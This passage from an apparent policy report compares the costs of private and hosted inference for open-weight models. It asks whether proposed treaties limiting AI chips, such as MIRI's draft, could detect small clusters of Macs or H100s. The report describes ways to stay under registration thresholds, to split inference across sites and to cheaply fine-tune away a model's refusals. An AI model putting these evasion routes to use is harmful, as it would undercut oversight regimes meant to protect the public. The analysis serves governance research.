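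Price is also why most of them use a hosting company. SnipVote reports that open-weight models cost an average of $0.28 per million input tokens and $1.62 per million output tokens. At those prices, the workload assumed for Airbnb would cost about $620 a day. Owning the servers might save some of that, but the company would need staff to maintain them, spare machines for breakdowns, and enough capacity for the busiest hour of the year.

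A private machine's cost per token depends mostly on how much of the day it is in use. The table below compares hosted output with two private setups from earlier sections. It assumes hardware lasts three years, electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and the gaming card draws 600 watts.

| Source of the output | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Average hosted open-weight model | $1.62 |
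| Muse Spark Open on four Macs, in use all day | about $14 |
| Muse Spark Open on four Macs, in use one hour a day | about $300 |
| Muse Glimmer on a gaming card the user already owns, electricity only | about $0.11 |

The models differ in quality, and hosts also charge for input. For a coding agent that sends 180 input tokens for each token it gets back, the average prices would add up to about $52 per million output tokens. But hosts usually give large discounts on text they have already processed. AISI's cost estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro implies about $2 per million output tokens at the same ratio, so the Macs would still be more expensive.

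The last row explains why many hobbyists run models at home anyway. They already own gaming cards that sit idle most of the day, and running a small model on one costs almost nothing. The small model can't do the same work as one 25 times its size, but it is good enough for many tasks.

Privacy is the other common reason to avoid a host. Hugging Face recommends running Muse Glimmer locally for document analysis and personal assistants, where users may not want to share their files. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) also lists data privacy and greater control among the reasons organizations adopt open-weight models. Organizations can often get enough privacy without buying chips. Airbnb didn't have to buy any to run Qwen in the United States, and the committees concluded that doing so substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data directly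 to China.

### Networks of gaming cards

Several projects have tried to combine idle gaming cards into the equivalent of a data center, some relying on volunteers and others paying the cards' owners. Petals, which researchers launched in 2022, splits a model by layers across strangers' computers. Its developers reported about one token per second for BLOOM, a dense model with 176 billion parameters. That is slower than most people read, though it let volunteers run a model that none of them could have held alone.

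The main problem is the delay between homes, which newer cards don't fix. DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits needs 11 RTX 5090 cards. If a message takes 30 milliseconds to travel between homes, each token spends about a third of a second in transit, so one user gets at most three tokens per second. Splitting every layer across the cards would be too slow to be practical, because four exchanges in each of 61 layers would take over seven seconds per token.

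A network can work on some requests while others are in transit, so its total throughput could be much higher than the speed one user gets. But volunteers switch off their computers. If each has a 5% chance of leaving within the hour, there is a 43% chance that at least one of the 11 will, and the network then has to find a replacement and rebuild the missing part of the KV cache. The volunteers' cards also process intermediate results from which their owners may be able to recover some of the text, so four Macs would be a better choice for confidential work.

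Small models avoid most of these difficulties because a single card can run Muse Glimmer, so the network only has to hand out separate jobs. Promoters often advertise the number of registered cards, which is a poor measure of output. Suppose a network has 100,000 registered cards, but only a tenth are online, a third of those have enough memory, and customers keep them busy half the time. On average, about 1,700 cards would be working. At Muse Glimmer's top speed, they would generate over 30 billion tokens a day, which is substantial, but all of it would come from a model well behind the frontier.

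### One user among trillions of tokens

A single private user hardly affects any of these statistics. If 1% of OpenRouter's 210 trillion weekly tokens are output, its customers receive about 300 billion output tokens a day. One gaming card running Muse Glimmer generates 20 million. If data centers generated every token on OpenRouter, adding this card would lower their share from 100% to 99.993%. Yet 20 million tokens a day may be more than enough for a dangerous project that needs expert help rather than a large volume of output.

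The users who move their inference out of data centers are also not a random sample. Some buyers already pay for isolation. According to IANS, the committees found procurement records for a Chinese military project that specified an offline network with models from four Chinese developers. Criminal groups have a similar reason to keep their work away from outside operators.

Modifying the model costs little compared with the hardware. Bot Mutiny cites the committees' figure of $4,400 for cutting refusals by Z.ai's newest model from roughly 95% of harmful requests to 3–6%. The buyer of a $22,299 Mac Studio could have the model modified on rented chips and run it at home.

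Attackers don't always try to hide their inference. The committees describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The model could have run on DeepSeek's own service, another host or a private machine. When careless or hurried criminals use hosts, the hosts can detect some of them and close their accounts. Stricter monitoring would catch more at first, but it would also give the rest a better reason to buy their own machines, and their departure would barely change the data centers' share of inference.

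## Where proposed limits on AI chips would fall

No hosting company can cut off someone who runs a downloaded model on private hardware, so any limit on that person has to act on the hardware or the model's weights. Several groups have published plans for international agreements that would track AI chips, but most of their proposed limits start at clusters hundreds or thousands of times faster than four Mac Studios.

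### How large a cluster has to be

The strictest of these limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that sees advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors to approve any above 10²². Owners would also have to keep any cluster of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" in a monitored facility. *Article II* of a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

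*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's. Only three limit a cluster's computing speed. The next table converts those limits to H100s and adds Baker and colleagues' definition of "large-scale". The last column uses an estimate of the Macs' speed that the next part of this section explains.

| Proposal | Smallest cluster it regulates | In H100s | Compared with four Mac Studios |
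|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | more than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 28 times as fast |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ operations per second | about 100 | 170 times |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ operations per second | about 1,000 | 1,700 times |
| Baker and colleagues | thousands of high-end chips | at least 2,000 | 3,500 times |

Another of the eight, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* by Scher and Thiergart (2025), catalogs methods including satellite surveillance, chip registries and remote kill switches. Koopmanschap and Barten count up to a hundred of them. The paper sets no threshold, so negotiators would still have to decide how small a cluster to apply them to.

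Baker and colleagues don't tie their definition to today's chips, because industrial computing power may become consumer-grade within a few years. Their threshold is meant to rise with the frontier. A rising threshold makes sense for overseeing the newest models, but a model that is dangerous today stays just as dangerous while the number of unregulated machines that can run it grows.

The plans also differ on which machines they cover. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only AI accelerators, the specialized chips in data centers, and leave consumer GPUs and ordinary processors to later research, so their analysis excludes Macs and gaming cards, no matter how many. MIRI's draft covers any chips that someone could set up to train or run AI, so a large enough collection of Macs would fall under it.

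### Sixteen H100s and four Mac Studios

MIRI's proposed limit starts above 16 H100-equivalents, so a group could buy two ordinary servers with eight H100s each without having to register them. Together the servers would have 1,280 GB of memory, 2.6 times the 493 GB that Muse Spark Open needs at 4 bits. Each server would have 640 GB, so the group could run a separate copy of the model on each.

In LMSYS's tests with DeepSeek's model, each baseline group of two such servers (16 H100s) generated roughly 8,600 tokens per second, or 740 million a day. That is about 230 times the output of four Mac Studios running Muse Spark Open.

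The Macs are much further below the limit. Apple (2026) publishes no figure in operations per second for the M5 Ultra, only that its peak AI computing speed is up to 4.5 times that of the M3 Ultra. But Zakharko (2025), in *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5*, measured the same kind of matrix circuits in an iPhone and found about 1,024 operations per GPU core per clock cycle. Zakharko expected the M5 Max to run at about 1.75 billion cycles per second. The M5 Ultra joins two M5 Max chips and has up to 80 GPU cores, which gives:

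1,024 × 80 × 1.75 billion ≈ 143 trillion operations per second

4 machines × 143 trillion ÷ 990 trillion ≈ 0.58 H100-equivalents

The clock speed is a guess from before the M5 Ultra came out, so the result could be somewhat off. But it would have to be too low by a factor of 28 for four Macs to reach the limit.

Together, the same four machines, with 256 GB each, have about 0.6 times the computing speed of one H100, but 1.4 times its memory bandwidth and 13 times its memory. Generating text for one user depends mainly on memory bandwidth and capacity. A limit on computing speed alone would therefore be based on the property that matters least for this use, and it would let one owner keep 110 M5 Ultra machines in the same room without registering them.

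The H20, NVIDIA's slowed-down chip for China, shows the same problem at a larger scale. Each H20 has about 15% of an H100's speed, so the 104 chips in 13 servers add up to only 15.6 H100-equivalents. But those servers would generate about 6.4 billion tokens a day at the rate Ant Group reached with DeepSeek-R1.

### Counting memory as well

MIRI has since added a memory limit to its proposed treaty, though to address training rather than inference. A developer could try to train a large model on many small clusters, each below the original limit, connected over slow links. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes simulations of this tactic and proposes a simple fix, which is to extend the treaty to clusters with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

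| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Memory | Above either limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 8 | 640 GB | no |
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | no, exactly at both |
| 1 Mac Studio with 512 GB | 0.14 | 512 GB | no |
| 4 Mac Studios with 256 GB | 0.58 | 1,024 GB | no |
| 4 Mac Studios with 512 GB | 0.58 | 2,048 GB | memory, if it counts |
| 104 H20s | 15.6 | 9,984 GB | memory |

The change helps with the H20s. It would not affect Muse Spark Open, because both Mac clusters that Meta supports have 1,024 GB. It also would not affect GLM-5.3, which should fit on a single machine. It would affect Kimi K3, whose 4-bit weights take up 1,490 GB, but an owner willing to accept some loss of quality could get back under the limit with a 3-bit version, which would need roughly 1,225 GB.

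It is unclear whether Apple's memory counts. The treaty's term is "accelerator memory", but MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, which usually means the stacked chips attached to data-center GPUs, and Macs use a different kind.

Scher and colleagues say that the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. If the memory limit fell in proportion, to 640 GB, the treaty would apply to both of Meta's Mac clusters. It would still not apply to five DGX Sparks, which have exactly 640 GB, or to the single Mac that can hold GLM-5.3. The limit would have to be around 450 GB to cover hardware that can hold GLM-5.3, and about 17 GB to cover hardware that can hold Muse Glimmer. A 17 GB limit would apply to millions of gaming computers.

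A memory limit also has to specify which memory it covers. DeepSeek's $10,000 server kept most of the model in ordinary memory and had one consumer GPU. A limit on accelerator memory would count little of that server's memory, while a limit on all memory would force companies to register ordinary database servers.

### Finding a cluster that small

Changing the number in the treaty would be easier than enforcing it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect that search to fail first as clusters get smaller.

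A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment large enough to be visible from satellites. In one test, software searching satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units look like those on ordinary commercial buildings. Four Mac Studios draw about 1.2 kilowatts and fit on a desk.

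Sales records can be more useful than satellites for finding clusters as small as 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace many of the others too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If each of those were equivalent to one H100, there would be enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16.

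MIRI's draft asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Six M5 Ultra Macs total 0.87 H100-equivalents, so a buyer could order a complete four-machine cluster at once and stay below that threshold. Governments could monitor sales of large-memory Macs specifically, but video editors and scientists buy them too.

Four of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe would probably fail at this size too. Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work depend on people who know about a cluster, and very few people need to know about a small one. Sensors that measure a data center's power use would miss it because its power use would fall within their margin of error. The other two layers don't help with a machine that nobody has found, because on-chip security features require chips that have them and traffic monitors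 require inspectors who can attach a device.

### Where limits on training work

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) states that its thresholds should prevent the training of superintelligence while leaving out most household and personal use. Computing speed is a sensible measure for that purpose. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Four Mac Studios running at half their peak speed would need about 13 months to reach the first figure and 110 years to reach the second.

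This reply is convincing for dangers from models that nobody has trained yet. A small cluster can't train the next frontier model, however much memory it has, and its owner can't run that model before someone else trains it.

The proposed halt on training fails once a dangerous model is available for download. Scher and colleagues accept this, and write that the halt has to come before anyone trains such a model, because otherwise governments would also have to control inference, using more invasive measures. They also consider it infeasible to stop people from using published weights.

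Their draft does try to stop people from improving those weights, by banning further training above 10²³ operations. That would prevent a large upgrade, but some important changes take far less computation. The House committees put the cost of removing most refusals from Z.ai's newest model at $4,400. If all of that money went to renting H100s at $2 an hour, and the chips ran at half their peak 8-bit speed, the work took about 8 × 10²¹ operations. That is less than a tenth of the ban's threshold and below the 10²² at which inspectors would have to approve the training.

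Distillation can be cheaper still. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. For DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model and its 800,000 examples, with an assumed 5,000 tokens per example, that gives:

6 × 32 billion × 800,000 × 5,000 ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations

Sixteen H100s could do that in about 14 hours. A limit on computing can keep a small group from creating a new frontier ability, but it can do little to stop that group from moving an existing one into a smaller model.

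### Where limits on large-scale use work

Another reply is that small-scale inference may be an acceptable risk. Baker and colleagues want to catch hidden uses such as disinformation farms, cyberattack operations and unsafe AI research, all at large scale.

The definition allows a lot of inference below its threshold. If 2,000 H100s ran DeepSeek's model as efficiently as in LMSYS's test, with a quarter of them processing input, they would generate about 360 billion tokens a day, somewhat more than the estimated output of all the models on OpenRouter. So the definition fits dangers that come from enormous volume, such as secretly replacing much of a country's workforce or running hundreds of thousands of AI researchers. Even a large disinformation campaign probably wouldn't need that much output.

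MIRI's limit is low enough to matter for some of these, but inference is easy to split between sites that each stay within it. Training a single model requires the chips to exchange data constantly, so dividing a cluster between distant sites slows training. For inference, a group that wants a billion tokens a day can put 16 H100s in each of two cities and give them separate jobs. The draft prohibits this because it also counts chips "networked to perform workloads together", but an inspector would have little evidence of the connection, since the two sites might exchange only a few text files a day.

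Even one unregistered site is enough for attacks on software. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox each required about 109 million output tokens, assuming 5% of the tokens were output. Sixteen H100s could generate that many in under four hours if the agents worked in parallel. Advice on building a weapon might take only a few million tokens, which the four Macs can generate in a day or two. The argument for tolerating small-scale use is weakest for software attacks and weapons advice.

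Rules for hosting companies could help with people who don't buy their own hardware. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that the main legal thresholds apply to training, not inference. Ansari examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that major providers already sell the underlying technology for 15 of them. But this assessment assumes a commercial provider, and Ansari treats consumer hardware and independently run open-weight models as a limit on what the methods can cover. A hosting platform's checks can still work after a model's weights are changed, but they don't apply to models run on private machines.

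### Restricting the supply of chips

Governments could instead restrict who can buy the hardware. This is easiest for AI accelerators, because a few companies control essential steps in their production. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. As a last resort, governments could stop production altogether.

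Under US export controls, the H20 was for a time the best NVIDIA chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, which a newer US policy allows NVIDIA to sell to China. But Ant Group's results with the H20 show that controls meant to restrict inference also need to limit memory capacity and bandwidth.

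Better chip controls could slow a country that wants to run millions of agents. They would do little about one small cluster, because its owner can use consumer products or chips already in circulation. The memory shortage more than doubled the cost of a desktop setup for a model the size of Muse Spark Open, probably a bigger increase than most governments would dare to cause on purpose. The setup still costs only about $43,000, which many criminal groups can afford.

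### Controlling weights instead of machines

For dangers that need only a small machine, a model's weights are a better target for limits than chips. A new frontier model starts out in one place, at an identifiable company, on thousands of chips that are hard to hide. Once the company publishes the weights, a government would have to deal with everyone who owns a large enough computer, rather than with one developer.

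Such a policy could require developers to test each new model before release and to keep the weights private if it shows a specified dangerous ability. Baker and colleagues list similar rules, including regular tests and a halt to large-scale deployment when a model's risks are unmanageable. A limit on publishing weights would go further by also preventing small-scale use by people outside the company. Inspectors would still need chip tracking to learn who is training large models, and therefore whose weights to check.

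Security would matter as much as the publication rule, since a thief can fit the weights on a single drive. Developers would also have to watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk to distill the model.

The rule would also have to apply in every country with a capable developer, because if even one were left out and willing to publish, the benefit would shrink to the usual lag of a few months. Ansari cites an argument by Gomes that restricting open-weight models without also governing hardware only displaces the risk. That seems right for a restriction on a few companies or one country, but less convincing for an agreement that covers every developer able to train such a model, because no one would be left to publish a substitute.

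Limits on AI chips would also deprive hospitals, small security teams and researchers of models they can run privately, and give a few companies more control over the strongest AI. That is a lot to give up to prevent ordinary cybercrime, especially as defenders use the same models. The limits are easier to justify for an ability such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, because defenders gain much less from having the model and a single success could kill a great many people.

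Weight controls can only help with abilities that no downloadable model has yet, so they come too late for GLM-5.3, which can already be downloaded. The remaining options are to fix vulnerable software, investigate crimes and make hosted models harder to misuse.

The proposed limits would not hold forever either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At that pace, training an equally capable model would take 10²² operations by early 2030, or about a week on 16 unregistered H100s. More dangerous models will eventually become this easy to train, and then a small group won't need anyone else's weights. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally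 a bad idea.
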